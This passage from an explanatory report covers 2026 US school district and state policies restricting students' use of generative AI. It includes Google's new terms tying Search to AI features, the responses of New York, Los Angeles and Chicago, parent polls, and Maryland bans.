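These results make search a more serious gap in a ban than slide layouts or predictive text. Even if a school blocks every chatbot by name, a student can still paste an essay question into the search box.

### Google's new terms

On 3 November Google changed its approach. In *Designing responsible AI for learning*, Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, announced that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be off in school students' accounts "until school administrators explicitly turn them on" (Phillips, 2026). He presented this as a way to give schools more control. In *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*, Schwartz (2026) quotes him as saying that Google had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers.

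Google was reversing what it had done in August for the three Gemini products and adding a condition for search. ABC News points out that the blog post does not explicitly say schools must accept AI to use the search engine, but Phillips had made that clear at a briefing the day before. He said a school that simply wanted AI off could choose "to not have Search on at all". He told the New York Times that students at such a school would see a message saying search was unavailable.

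The first reports made the condition sound broader than it is. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students at schools that reject* (2026) reported that opting out of AI tools would also mean losing search. Google then clarified on X that schools could leave Gemini and Gemini Notebook off and still use search, LA School Report found. They could not remove AI Overviews and AI Mode from the search engine itself. The table combines Google's terms with details from Ross (2026), in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*

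| Google service | Default for students under the new terms | What a school can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Gemini Notebook | Off | Leave them off and still use Search |
| Gemini in Classroom | Off | Turn it on or leave it off |
| Search | Off | Turn it on with AI included, or go without it |
| Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive | No change | Keep using them without Search |

Google promised details "in the coming months", before the changes begin, but gave no start date. News reports give slightly different dates. LA School Report says January, Ross expects early 2027, and McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, says only "next year". Any of these dates would fall during the New York and Los Angeles moratoriums.

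Google is also building Guided Learning into search. If a student pastes in a physics problem or asks for help with a book report, the search engine is supposed to respond with questions and steps instead of an answer. Google planned to first pilot it in selected US schools later in November. Ross reports that districts will be able to choose this version instead of open-ended AI chat, but advises them to confirm the options before making plans.

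Guided Learning might address some of the problems the institute found in its homework tests, provided that students cannot leave it as easily as they could in Gemini. It would not satisfy either city's current rules, because a chatbot that gives a 12-year-old hints is still student-facing generative AI.

Google's reason for the condition is that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", Phillips told the New York Times. Ross replies that this does not prove Google cannot offer a version without generative AI. Workarounds in some districts partly support him, since students there can get the ordinary links without seeing a summary. However, a plug-in may only hide a summary that Google has already produced. Building a search engine that never produces one could take more work, and Google has not explained how much.

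### How the two cities responded

The Los Angeles district had known since at least September that its filter stopped students from opening AI websites but did not remove AI Overviews from their search results. The district told students not to interact with the overviews. Klein calls this an imperfect solution, because students cannot "unsee" an answer at the top of the page. The instruction would also be hard to enforce, since a student can read the summary without clicking on anything.

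When Google announced its terms, the district first said it was reviewing them. Members of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens raised concerns at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday 13 November. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". By Monday the summaries were gone from district devices.

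The district made no announcement. Parents confirmed the change by sending the group videos of their children's laptop screens, ABC News reported. Officials then said they had temporarily suspended AI Overviews so that students' experiences would be "age-appropriate and safe". They did not explain how they had done so or how long the suspension would last. ABC News thought the district had probably used another company's tool, and Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*, also says it reportedly used a third-party app. The timing suggests that the meeting or Google's terms prompted the district to act, but no official has said so.

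Gonez also argued that it was no coincidence that Google had acted after the country's two largest districts restricted AI, but offered no evidence of Google's motive beyond the timing. Google says it was responding to requests for more control. That is believable for the Gemini products, which many schools had not wanted on by default, but it does not explain why a school that asks for AI to be off should also lose the search engine.

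In New York, Mamdani accused Google of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools" (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*). Kelly Clancy, the parent campaigner, wanted the city to use the dispute to "wean ourselves off of Google". By 3 December, the city's schools were using workarounds to block Google's AI on student devices, and officials were considering other search engines (Zimmer, 2026, *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?*).

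In early December, students in both cities could still use Google Search at school, and their districts were trying to keep the AI out of it. Once the new terms begin, the districts could turn Search on and keep hiding the AI with their own tools, but it is unclear whether Google would allow this or whether the tools would still work. ABC News reports that some districts are considering dropping Google products entirely unless the company gives them a permanent way to avoid the AI.

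Changing only the search engine would be much easier, because under Google's terms the change would not affect Classroom or Docs. A fourth-grader looking up the water cycle might hardly notice the difference. But other search engines may also have AI summaries, and the district would have to check each one's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with school systems.

### Do bans push companies to change?

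Lee told Klein that it would be very difficult, and maybe impossible, for a district to block generative AI, because the technology is "entering into so much stuff" and is hard to separate from older kinds of AI. He expects blocking it to become harder. But he understands why the two districts want to look more closely at AI tools, especially those that students use themselves.

Clancy calls it "a lazy argument" to say schools should not try to ban AI because it is in everything. In her view, restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies how technology affects families, agrees that districts can turn off the most troubling student-facing parts of their software. She says that AI's effects on students are largely untested and that its need for data puts their privacy at risk. She hopes the moratoriums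 will produce ideas about how to build safe products for schools, and says "we're just not even close" to having them now.

Jones would rather let schools or communities decide than have one set of rules for a whole city, because families in a large district often disagree about technology. But local decisions would make a ban harder to enforce, because a single school has less power than New York's education department to make a software company change its product, and probably has no staff to write a plug-in.

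Lee is probably right that no district can remove all generative AI from its schools, but Clancy and Jones's argument does not require that. A partial ban may still keep a chatbot from doing an 11-year-old's fractions in class. Their claim about companies is harder to judge. Google turned Gemini on by default in August and promised in November to turn it off, which looks like a response to pressure. But educators, parents and child development experts were already complaining before the two cities acted, so the moratoriums were at most part of the reason. Schools depend on Google most for search, and the company has so far refused to offer a version of it without AI.

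The districts' size may explain some of this. New York and Los Angeles together have roughly 1.3 million students, less than 1 per cent of Google Classroom's users worldwide. The two districts matter more to a company such as Amira, which sells mainly to schools and could lose a large customer. A ban in two cities is therefore more likely to change Amira's reading program than Google Search, unless many other districts demand the same change.

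## How were the decisions received?

Parent campaigners in both cities welcomed the limits, and in a national poll taken the following week, most parents supported keeping AI chatbots away from students during the school day. Some critics thought the districts had gone too far, while others wanted New York to go further.

Mills Rodrigo reports that members of Schools Beyond Screens came to the Los Angeles committee meeting on 2 September with appeals for a moratorium and had to rewrite them on the spot. Sandra Martinez Roe began by saying "we are asking", then corrected herself and thanked the district.

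In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul and several state and city legislators praised the policy. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former middle school maths teacher, argued for acting early. According to a transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office, he said the state had more than a decade of research on phones and social media before it restricted phones in schools, and he did not want to wait that long again. He also recalled Photomath, an app that solved a photographed maths problem and listed the steps a student was supposed to write out. The education department had left teachers to deal with it alone. But Photomath ran on students' phones, so a ban on AI in school software would have done little to limit its use for homework.

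### Will poorer children miss out?

In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026), Jean-Claude Brizard calls New York City's move a "knee-jerk reaction". David Banks had used much the same words in 2023 about the ChatGPT block. Brizard runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit that works on technology and equity, and he taught and led schools in New York before running the districts in Chicago and Rochester. He expected children of middle- and upper-income parents to learn to use AI anyway, and said that "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer". Details of the policy were still emerging when he spoke.

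Alpha School, a private school in Manhattan's Financial District, is an extreme example of the divide he describes. It charges close to $65,000 a year, and its students spend two hours a day on academic work with AI tutoring software and the rest of the day in workshops. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman has promoted it as a breakthrough. The city's moratorium does not apply to private schools, so a 10-year-old whose family can pay may get far more access to AI than any public school student will.

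It is unclear whether those children learn more. Gioino (2026) notes in *Mamdani to New York City kids* that Alpha does not have to report its results to the state, so its claim that students rank in the top 1 to 2 per cent nationally is hard to check. Internal documents obtained by the news site 404 Media showed poorly structured AI-written lessons and illogical multiple-choice questions. An Alpha spokesperson said that learning scientists had helped build the platform.

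Supporters of the moratorium reply to Brizard that access to a chatbot is not the same as learning, and that schools can teach children how AI works without having them use it. The Turkish trial gives them some support, since unrestricted access harmed exam results. If a wealthier child mainly uses ChatGPT to finish her homework, a poorer classmate may be better off without it.

But schools can offer more than access, because teachers can show students how to check a chatbot's answers, which some parents lack the time or knowledge to do. New York has given details of its AI lessons only for high school, so it is unclear what younger children will learn about AI in class. Its high school pilots could also widen the gap, because schools have to apply, and those with more staff and better equipment may find that easier.

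The equity problem may be worse in Los Angeles. The district's AI block presumably still applies when students take their school laptops home, so a teenager with no other computer cannot use AI on a laptop in the evening, while a classmate who owns one can. Many students could use a phone instead, but revising a long essay is hard on a phone.

### Are the limits too weak?

Kelly Clancy, who leads Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, was disappointed for the opposite reason. She told Klein in a statement that, as her group understood it, the guidance did not "significantly change the material conditions" of children in the city's schools. She said children above second grade would have only "easily ignored recommendations" on screen time, and high schoolers in the pilots would be "guinea pigs for big tech" before the city had set up proper safeguards.

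She is right that the minutes are only recommended. Her broader claim that little will change is harder to assess, because the city does not know how much AI its schools were using. The limits do change something for the families who complained to Council Member Lincoln Restler. He said he had received dozens of complaints last year about children at one school talking into AI programs to learn to read, and that the teachers and principal there did not want the software either.

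Chancellor Samuels anticipated criticism of the pilots at the press conference, saying that some people would see no place for AI in a classroom and others would want schools to move faster, and that neither instinct served students well. He said older students needed careful preparation for a world in which AI is already part of daily life. The pilots come with time limits and a trained teacher in the room, but Clancy's objection still has force. Testing a product on students is easier to justify if someone learns from the test, and the city started inviting schools to apply before it had finished its plan for evaluating the results.

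Other campaigners were happier. The AIM coalition called the policy a "step in the right direction". Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher in Harlem who belongs to the coalition through a caucus of the teachers' union, told Mills Rodrigo that members were "overall very pleased". They still objected to the pilots, the light restrictions on staff and the lack of measures for judging AI tools. David Monahan of Fairplay, the Boston children's advocacy group, also welcomed the policy but said it raised "serious concerns" and that the city could still adopt the two-year pause.

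Martina Meijer, the fourth-grade teacher who had spoken against AI at City Hall, wanted stricter rules for high schools. She argued that teenagers are especially vulnerable because even adults rely on chatbots for free therapy. The city's ban on companion chatbots partly addresses her concern, but school rules can do little about teenagers who confide in ChatGPT on their phones outside school.

*Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash,' Parent Advocates Say* (Klein, 2026) reports that many parent campaigners considered AI bans a good step but also wanted limits on screen time and on platforms such as YouTube, and worried about data privacy. Los Angeles had already restricted YouTube and set screen-time limits for every grade, which may help explain why campaigners there had less to complain about in September.

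### Did parents get a say?

Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, called New York's announcement "a political mess". She told Klein that parents "were promised a voice and got a policy handed to them after the ...".

Several New York politicians described the same events as a success for public participation. "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes. Government listened," said Council Member Rita Joseph, a public school parent. Restler credited Samuels with personally consulting people across the city.

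Both accounts are partly true. Many parents commented on the March draft, and Samuels changed his position after hearing from critics. But the city then replaced the policy they had commented on. Families learned the new rules eight days before classes began and had to wait until late October for the names of the restricted products. Rodrigues's group also opposes AI bans, so she had reason to dislike the result as well as the process. AIM wanted a stricter policy but shares her interest in the process, and has asked for parents, teachers and students to help shape the long-term rules.

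Her complaint fits Los Angeles better. Even the elected board members on the AI committee there did not know about the block until staff told them in public. The surprise caused little anger among the parents in the room because they wanted the block. Parents who wanted to keep AI had no chance to argue for it beforehand, and the district did not announce its survey of families until November.

Such complaints extend beyond these two cities. *Agency in the Algorithm*, a report by the education nonprofit Bellwether, concludes that most parents have had no meaningful part in decisions about AI at school. The report draws on interviews with researchers, parent advocates and district leaders, which are stronger evidence of how parents are left out than of how many are.

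### Why may teachers use AI when students may not?

Teachers in both cities may use software that their students may not, and some companies offer it to teachers free. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* takes its title from this contrast. New York, however, does not let staff accept such offers.

The Turkish study of teachers suggested that students are still affected by AI when they read a worksheet drafted by a chatbot. According to Klein, teachers in New York may also use AI, with caution, to analyse student data, so a ban on student use does not address part of the campaigners' privacy complaint. A 15-year-old may also be hard to persuade that AI weakens thinking if she knows her teacher used it to plan the lesson.

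The usual defence is that teachers and students have different jobs. A teacher who asks a chatbot for ten fraction problems already knows how to do fractions and can throw out a bad question. A sixth-grader who asks it for the answers skips the practice she needs.

That defence depends on teachers checking what the software produces, and many have had little help with this. More than half of the teachers in an NPR/Ipsos poll said their school had given them no guidance on handling AI, Axios reported. According to the National Parents Union, 60 per cent of teachers use AI and 18 per cent have had training.

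In 2025 the United Federation of Teachers (UFT) and its national union started a partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft to train educators, according to Zimmerman's *New York teachers union calls for aggressive limits on AI and screens*. Mary Vaccaro, the UFT's vice president for education, said there were conversations "at every level" about cutting students' screen time, and that the unions were also helping teachers use AI in their own work.

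The partnership gives the unions some reason to defend teachers' use of AI, but the UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, still demanded more of technology companies. In a UFT statement, he said the screen limits made sense and gave schools enough flexibility for disabled students and English learners, but that the AI policy "leaves many questions unanswered". He wanted the education department to insist on safeguards before it buys a product, so that teachers would not have to work out afterwards whether their software complied.

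### Preparing students for work

Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, the city's technology industry group, was the main voice for employers in New York's announcement. In a statement published by the NYC Mayor's Office, she recommended that high schoolers get more than an hour a week with AI career tools, citing a report by the property company CBRE that New York now has more technology jobs than the San Francisco Bay Area. She also said that strong guardrails should allow "age-appropriate learning" even in younger grades, which suggests that her group would like some AI use there too. But she credited the mayor and chancellor with listening to all sides.

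Gioino connects her comments to an open letter from more than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft, Adobe, Dell, AMD and IBM. They want every US high school to require computer science and AI education so that children become "AI creators, not just consumers". This does not conflict with a moratorium that ends at eighth grade, but it makes New York's two 45-minute modules a year look like too little for students who join neither a pilot nor a career course.

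Mamdani accepts that schools must prepare teenagers for an "AI-saturated world", so his disagreement with the industry is mostly about how old students should be when they start using AI and how much they should use it. Today's eighth-graders will not finish high school until 2031, when the chatbots they might have practised on this year will be long out of date. The ability to read an answer critically should still be useful then.

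This reply is weaker for Los Angeles, where this year's 12th-graders will leave school in 2027. Officials there announced no exception for career courses, so a student who needs to practise with AI for a job may have to do it outside school, on her own device. Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) reported that nearly eight in ten teachers in the NPR/Ipsos poll, conducted before the two announcements, said schools should teach responsible AI use.

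### Students and the exceptions

Students took less part in the public debate than adults. Assembly Member Jo Anne Simon met about four teams of students who were trying out the pilot tools at the Brooklyn school where Mamdani made his announcement. She said that they wanted to think critically and did not want AI to give them an answer, but that young people do not necessarily know the difference. Students at an event hosted by the mayor are unlikely to be typical. In Los Angeles, EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reported mixed reactions from students and education experts in October.

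Simon, who once taught deaf students and chaired a dyslexia society, also praised New York's focus on assistive technology. Assembly Member Robert Carroll called the exception for disabled students "essential". Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools who now directs an education programme at the Aspen Institute, a think tank, was more worried about bans in general. She told Axios that technology has many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English, and that "we shouldn't throw that out". She said it was too early to judge the quality of either city's policy.

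New York's exceptions address much of her concern, if schools apply them consistently. Los Angeles officials announced no similar exception to their AI block, so English learners who relied on AI translators have less protection there.

### What polls found afterwards

The most useful poll since the announcements is in the National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026). The polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,528 parents nationwide from 7 to 11 September.

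| Proposal | Parents in favour |
|---|---|
| Ban technology companies from harvesting children's data | 86% |
| Teach students about AI safety | 85% |
| Bar schools from buying unproven technology | 81% |
| Train every teacher in AI literacy | 79% |
| Limit, but do not ban, screen time for learning from kindergarten to 2nd grade | 78% |
| Teach students to use AI tools effectively | 77% |
| Ban students from using AI chatbots during the school day | 71% |
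| Ban screen time for learning from kindergarten to 2nd grade | 11% |

The National Parents Union presents these results as proof that parents do not want bans. It says the ban side "never cracks one in eight". That figure leaves out the 71 per cent who supported banning chatbots during the school day. The group argues that these parents object only to unsupervised use, but the proposal in its published results does not mention supervision.

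Seventy-one per cent of parents supported a chatbot ban and 77 per cent supported lessons in using AI effectively. Those figures add up to 148 per cent, so at least 48 per cent of parents must have supported both. Many parents evidently see no contradiction between keeping chatbots out of the school day and having their children learn about AI. Parents were divided on AI itself, with 46 per cent saying it helps and 41 per cent saying it hurts.

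The result on young children's screens is less favourable to the two cities, since both forbid individual device use in the earliest grades. However, teachers may still show something on a screen to the whole class, so some parents who preferred a limit to a ban might accept these rules.

*Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (Terry, 2026) reported in November that 56 per cent of parents wanted schools to block students' AI use completely, and that another quarter wanted less of it. These figures come from the Institute for Family Studies survey of July, so they show what parents thought before New York and Los Angeles acted.

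Opinion among adults in general may be turning against AI in schools. KYMA's *NBC News poll shows Americans’ views on AI* reported an earlier NBC News Decision Desk poll in which 53 per cent said schools that use AI prepare students better and 47 per cent favoured schools that prohibit it. On 17 September, 710 WOR's *Most Americans Think AI Is Doing More Harm Than Good In Schools* (2026) reported a new NBC poll in which most adults thought AI was doing more harm than good in education, and growing numbers preferred schools that avoid it. Neither poll shows whether the news from the two cities changed anyone's mind.

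Party loyalty explains little of this. Republican and Democratic parents were within four points of each other on every technology policy in the September poll. Politicians do not divide neatly by party either. Klein points out that Mamdani, a democratic socialist, had taken a position close to that of Utah's Republican legislature. President Trump has promoted AI in schools, but the Surgeon General's office in his administration advised schools to cut screen time.

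### How the media described the policies

National coverage mostly treated the two decisions as part of a wider opposition to classroom technology. Axios wrote of an "AI backlash" and "sweeping AI bans". The Los Angeles Times called the Los Angeles moratorium another big move to limit classroom computer time, in a passage reproduced in Syracuse University's *Jing Lei Discusses AI Ban with Los Angeles Times* (2026). The New York Times credited "an extraordinary movement, driven by parents", according to the Institute for Family Studies.

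Some shorter accounts made the policies sound broader than they are. The day after the announcement, 710 WOR's *Are New Yorkers On Board With Mamdani’s AI Ban* (2026) summed up the news as "Mamdani bans AI in NYC public schools". New York City Public Schools states that the student restrictions apply to generative AI, which teachers and some high school students may still use. The headline on Terry's article, which says parents want AI "banned from classrooms", is also too broad, because the 56 per cent were answering a question about students' use.

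New York's moratorium runs from age two through eighth grade, so it is wrong to describe it as a rule for primary schools alone, or to say that it starts in kindergarten, as the Institute for Family Studies did. The institute also dated the Los Angeles moratorium two days after New York's, although both became public on 2 September. Klein reported that New York's screen rules ban school-issued devices through second grade, but they ban only individual use, with exceptions such as tests.

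New York's City Hall added to the confusion by announcing the "Nation's Broadest Generative AI Moratorium in Schools". New York's moratorium covers more students, but the one in Los Angeles covers every grade. *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026) described New York's approach as similar but "less broad", which is accurate for the grades covered and the exceptions allowed.

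## Are other US districts and states following?

At least two other school districts stopped students from using generative AI in the three months after the New York and Los Angeles announcements: Frederick County, Maryland, in October, and Chicago in November. Campaigners elsewhere have asked for similar bans, but their school boards have not yet adopted them. Several large districts chose earlier in 2026 to let students use AI. The state laws from that year deal more with devices and teachers than with students' use of chatbots.

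### The Chicago pledge

In the summer of 2026 a parents' group, Illinois Families for Public Schools, asked every candidate for the Chicago school board to promise a three-year moratorium on generative AI. The election on 3 November was the first in which voters chose all 21 members. Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026) counted 23 signers among 45 candidates at the start of September. The group's scorecard, *CPS Board Candidates*, lists 24 who signed, one who refused and 21 who had not replied.

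Signers also promised to appoint a chief privacy officer, limit screen time in every grade and allow no individual devices before third grade. They would bar schools from collecting biometric data, such as face scans and voiceprints, unless a disabled student's IEP or 504 plan required it. The pledge is stricter than either city's policy because its AI ban would last three years and, Chalkbeat reports, cover teachers as well as students.

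Cassie Creswell, who runs the group, argued that AI's risks to students currently outweigh its benefits, citing a 2026 report from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. She particularly objected to Amira, the reading program that records children's voices. The district said Amira had shown promising results as a supplement to ordinary teaching.

Some people who shared her worries still thought the pledge went too far. Janice Jackson, the former head of Chicago's schools, called many classroom products "junk" but opposed an outright ban, partly because students in better-resourced districts would learn to use AI anyway. Debby Pope, a board member and retired teacher, signed even though she feared a complete ban would make it harder to teach students about a technology they already use. Ellen Rosenfeld, who was running unopposed, did not sign. She was uncomfortable with a multiyear commitment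 and unsure the board had the power to impose it.

### Who won in November

Jessica Biggs, a former teacher and principal who had signed the pledge, won the board presidency. She had 48 per cent of the vote the morning after the election (Koumpilova, *Chicago Elects Jessica Biggs, Current School Board Member and Former Principal*, 2026). Hilario Dominguez, a teachers' union organiser who had also signed, had 30 per cent. Victor Henderson, a lawyer, had 17 per cent and had refused to sign because he thought the pledge would leave students knowing too little about AI, according to Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026).

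At least six winners of the other 20 seats had signed: Pope, Claudia Peralta, Ebony DeBerry, Norma Rios-Sierra, Karen Zaccor and Che "Rhymefest" Smith. Two more signers, Michilla Blaise and Jason Dones, were narrowly ahead in *Chicago School Board Election Results* (Kelleher, 2026), published on 4 November. Including Biggs, the new board will have at least seven signers, or nine if both leads held, and a majority is 11.

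The total may be higher. Axios reported in August that most candidates backed by the Chicago Teachers Union had signed, and Kelleher expected eight or nine close allies of the union to sit on the board. If all those allies signed, Biggs and Smith, who are not affiliated with the union, would bring the total to 10 or 11.

The election was a poor test of what voters thought about AI. Both leading candidates for board president had signed, and Biggs campaigned on the district's finances and on reading and maths goals for the youngest children, WTTW News' *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago’s First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education* (2026) reported. Two sitting members who had signed, Ed Bannon and Aaron "Jitu" Brown, lost to candidates who outspent them by about six to one and nine to one. Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026) described the new board as divided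 mainly over the union's influence. Biggs and the union's allies are on opposite sides, so the moratorium is one of the few promises they share.

### What Chicago has done since

Chicago's new school board takes office in January 2027, and the outgoing board had not adopted a moratorium by early December. As in Los Angeles, district staff acted before the board did. By 11 November they had blocked students from using generative AI, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine* (Seminera, 2026). *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account* (CBS News) reported that the block applied to student accounts.

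The November block probably changed less than it seems. Chicago Public Schools was already blocking unapproved AI products on its network. It had also considered giving high school students access to Gemini, but put the plan on hold in May after hearing from teachers. In August, Eng (2026) reported in *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year* that the district was keeping Amira, its AI reading tool for younger children. Neither Seminera nor CBS News mentions Amira in connection with the November block, so second-graders in Chicago may still be reading aloud to a program that New York has restricted.

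Google's new terms for search then became the more pressing problem. On 11 November, students, parents and some board members protested outside Google's Chicago office. At a board committee meeting on 3 December, the district's chief information officer, Ed Wagner, promised to update its filters that night, test them for a week and then remove Google's AI summaries district-wide. He was also looking at other search engines, according to Kelleher (2026) in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*.

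The district is writing a longer-term policy with an association of large urban school systems and plans to bring it to the board. At the same meeting, a mother said her young children had casually mentioned watching TV or doing an online lesson at school. She wanted to know about such screen time so she could decide what to allow at home. Superintendent Macquline King said the district would work with its unions on a way to tell parents.

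### Maryland's bans and proposals

Frederick County adopted the broadest new ban. On 7 October its school board voted 6–1 to stop students from using AI in every grade from pre-kindergarten to 12th (Rajaee, 2026, *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use*). The ban covers the same grades as the Los Angeles limits, but Frederick County's elected board members made the decision in a public vote.

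Frederick County had introduced Gemini only weeks before the board reversed course, according to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026). An editorial reprinted in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *What other newspapers are saying* (2026) praised the board for reaching "a good place" after weeks of debate and argued that a pause was necessary because so much about the technology was unknown.

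A state law helps explain why Maryland boards were discussing AI that autumn. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026) requires every county school board to have an AI policy and the state education department to publish guidance. WTOP News' *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies* (2026) reported in July that districts had until the autumn to set their policies. A board can comply by setting conditions for student use rather than banning it.

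Anne Arundel County may also limit students' use of AI. In October its board discussed a draft that told the district to set "expectations, conditions and limitations" for that use. Parents and teachers urged board members to restrict it (Calefati, 2026, *Anne Arundel parents, teachers urge school board to restrict AI*). The superintendent, Mark Bedell, then held community meetings because he had promised to hear from families before recommending a policy. *Ban it or embrace it?* (Calefati, 2026) found parents divided in mid-November.

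A ban is also only a proposal in Baltimore. Local members of Schools Beyond Screens, the group that began in Los Angeles, hope to influence the city's school technology policy, according to *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools* (Lora, 2026). Some teachers have already changed their classes. Lee Krempel, who teaches 12th-grade English, has students do many assignments with pen and paper and explains to them what research has found about relying too heavily on AI.

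### Districts that acted before September

Fairfax County, Virginia, adopted a rule much like New York's, seven weeks before New York did. On 16 July its school board barred elementary school students from using generative AI and ended tablet and laptop use in preschool and kindergarten, with a few narrow exceptions, FFXnow (2026) reported. The board also asked the superintendent to study further limits, such as a YouTube ban that would exempt videos embedded in a teacher's presentation. The district planned to test a "whitelist" firewall, which lets students open only approved sites. This would block new chatbots that an ordinary filter might miss, but it could also block useful websites until someone approved them.

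Smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT by early September, according to Sequeira, who does not name the districts. Some let students use approved products under a teacher's supervision. The rules range from a ban on one website to general conditions for using AI.

In March 2026, Boulder Valley, Colorado, blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices because of two new or planned features, a group chat and an adult mode. Lynn Gershman, the district's academic services director, said in Axios' *BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns* (2026) that staff could not monitor the group chats, which students might use for bullying or hate speech. These objections concern one product's safety and would not be a reason to block a maths tutor that lacked both features.

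In late 2025, the school board in Derby, Kansas, adopted AI policies and rules on parents' right to opt out. The Sentinel's *Derby schools pass AI, parental opt-out policies* (2026) reported that board member Cathy Boote had become worried about deepfakes, which are AI-made pictures and videos of people doing or saying things they never did. Her concern was different from Chancellor Samuels's fear that children would miss out on practice, so having AI rules doesn't necessarily mean a district agrees with New York.

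### Districts that let students use AI

Denver's public schools, which have 89,000 students, blocked ChatGPT for students in January 2026 but kept Gemini. Richard Charles, the district's chief information officer, wrote to families that the district encouraged students and staff to explore AI and had other tools for doing so safely. Charles (2026) said Gemini met all of the district's safety and privacy rules. In an article published by ParentsTogether, a deputy superintendent said another reason was that Gemini worked better with the district's monitoring.

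Staff are more likely to notice a problem under Denver's approach than if students used ChatGPT through personal accounts. The approach does not show whether Gemini is safe or helps students learn. The Youth AI Safety Institute rated Gemini's school version "High Risk" the same month. Under Google's new terms, Gemini will be off by default, so Denver will presumably have to opt in again in 2027.

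Palm Beach County, Florida, left more of the decision to teachers. On 15 April, its school board approved a policy that lets students use AI unless a teacher limits or prohibits it for an assignment (Washington, 2026, *Palm Beach County schools adopt limits for artificial intelligence use*). An English teacher could, for instance, let students ask a chatbot for objections to their argument but require them to write the essay without it. The policy bars AI in standardised tests, including Advanced Placement and International Baccalaureate exams, unless a student has a documented exception. New York's abandoned March draft had also relied on teachers' judgement.

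Two large Maryland districts have also allowed some student use. Students in Prince George's County have tried AI in several district-approved pilot programmes. Montgomery County has concentrated on AI for teachers. It monitors students' use more heavily, and mainly uses AI with students to teach them to be open about when they use it. Cecil TV's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies* quotes one argument for such programmes, that students need to learn how the tools work and when to trust them.

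These policies date from the summer or earlier, so they do not show how the districts responded to New York and Los Angeles. Districts can also change their positions quickly. In August Chicago's district said it "embraces AI's potential to enhance learning", and a group of its high school students had spent the summer drafting an AI handbook. By mid-November the district had blocked students from using chatbots.

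### State laws and bills

Utah passed one of the clearest state laws on AI in schools in 2026. It bans schools from using AI to grade students' work or make high-stakes decisions about their learning, and it sets substantial limits on screen time, especially in the early elementary grades, Klein reports. The AI provisions mainly restrict schools' use of the technology, so the grading ban alone would not stop a student from asking a chatbot for help with an essay. New York City also forbids teachers from grading with AI, but its moratorium on student use goes further than Utah's law.

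More than a dozen states considered similar legislation in their 2026 sessions. Seven, some led by Republicans and some by Democrats, enacted laws on school-issued devices and digital tools, according to an EdWeek Market Brief count that Klein cites without listing the states. These seven states have not necessarily banned student AI, because a law on school devices could, for example, limit a first-grader's time on a tablet without mentioning AI.

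In July, Illinois's state board of education released a 400-page AI guide that does not call for a moratorium, Axios reported. The guide stresses human relationships in teaching and leaves decisions about AI's purpose to local schools. It cites Chicago's AI guidebook as a model. Because the guide is not binding, it neither required Chicago to block chatbots in November nor prevented it from doing so.

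In New York State, Assembly Member Robert Carroll has introduced a bill similar to the city's policy. A state law could extend such limits to districts that have taken no action, and a future mayor could not withdraw it. The bill is not yet law, and if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it in January.

Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Axios that several other states were considering strong legal safeguards. Fairplay campaigns for such safeguards, and a bill under consideration may never reach a vote.

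### Mixed signals from Washington

President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 calling for AI throughout elementary and secondary education, including training teachers to use it in lessons and in their own work. First Lady Melania Trump later appeared with a humanoid robot at a White House summit and described a future robot teacher that would always be patient and available and could teach children classical studies. Klein notes that nobody has built such a teacher yet.

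Kirsten Baesler, the assistant secretary for elementary and secondary education, has urged schools to judge technology by its educational value and not only by how many minutes students spend on it each week. A few weeks before New York's announcement, her department also sent a letter distinguishing classroom technology from recreational use, K-12 Dive reported. By Baesler's standard, a district would ask whether a child had learned anything from 30 minutes with a reading program before deciding whether 30 minutes was too long.

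Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise thought New York's policy did not honour the letter. He compared banning AI in classroom tools to asking someone to remove added sugar from their food, because both are everywhere. But the department acknowledged in the letter that states and districts should set their own policies on screen time and technology, so New York was within its rights. Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, agreed with Baesler that "screen value" matters more than minutes. She was more hopeful than Brizard about the moratorium, which she saw as a chance to gather evidence on which tools work.

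The Surgeon General's advice to cut screen time partly conflicts with Trump's enthusiasm for AI, but a district could largely accommodate both by training teachers to use AI while young children work on paper. Districts that want students to use AI may get little help. Education technology experts told senators at a June hearing that federal resources for this were lacking, according to *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026).

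### Did New York and Los Angeles start the trend?

The table puts the main district decisions of 2026 in order, including those that kept AI available. It leaves out proposals.

| Date | District | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January | Denver | Blocked ChatGPT for students but kept Gemini |
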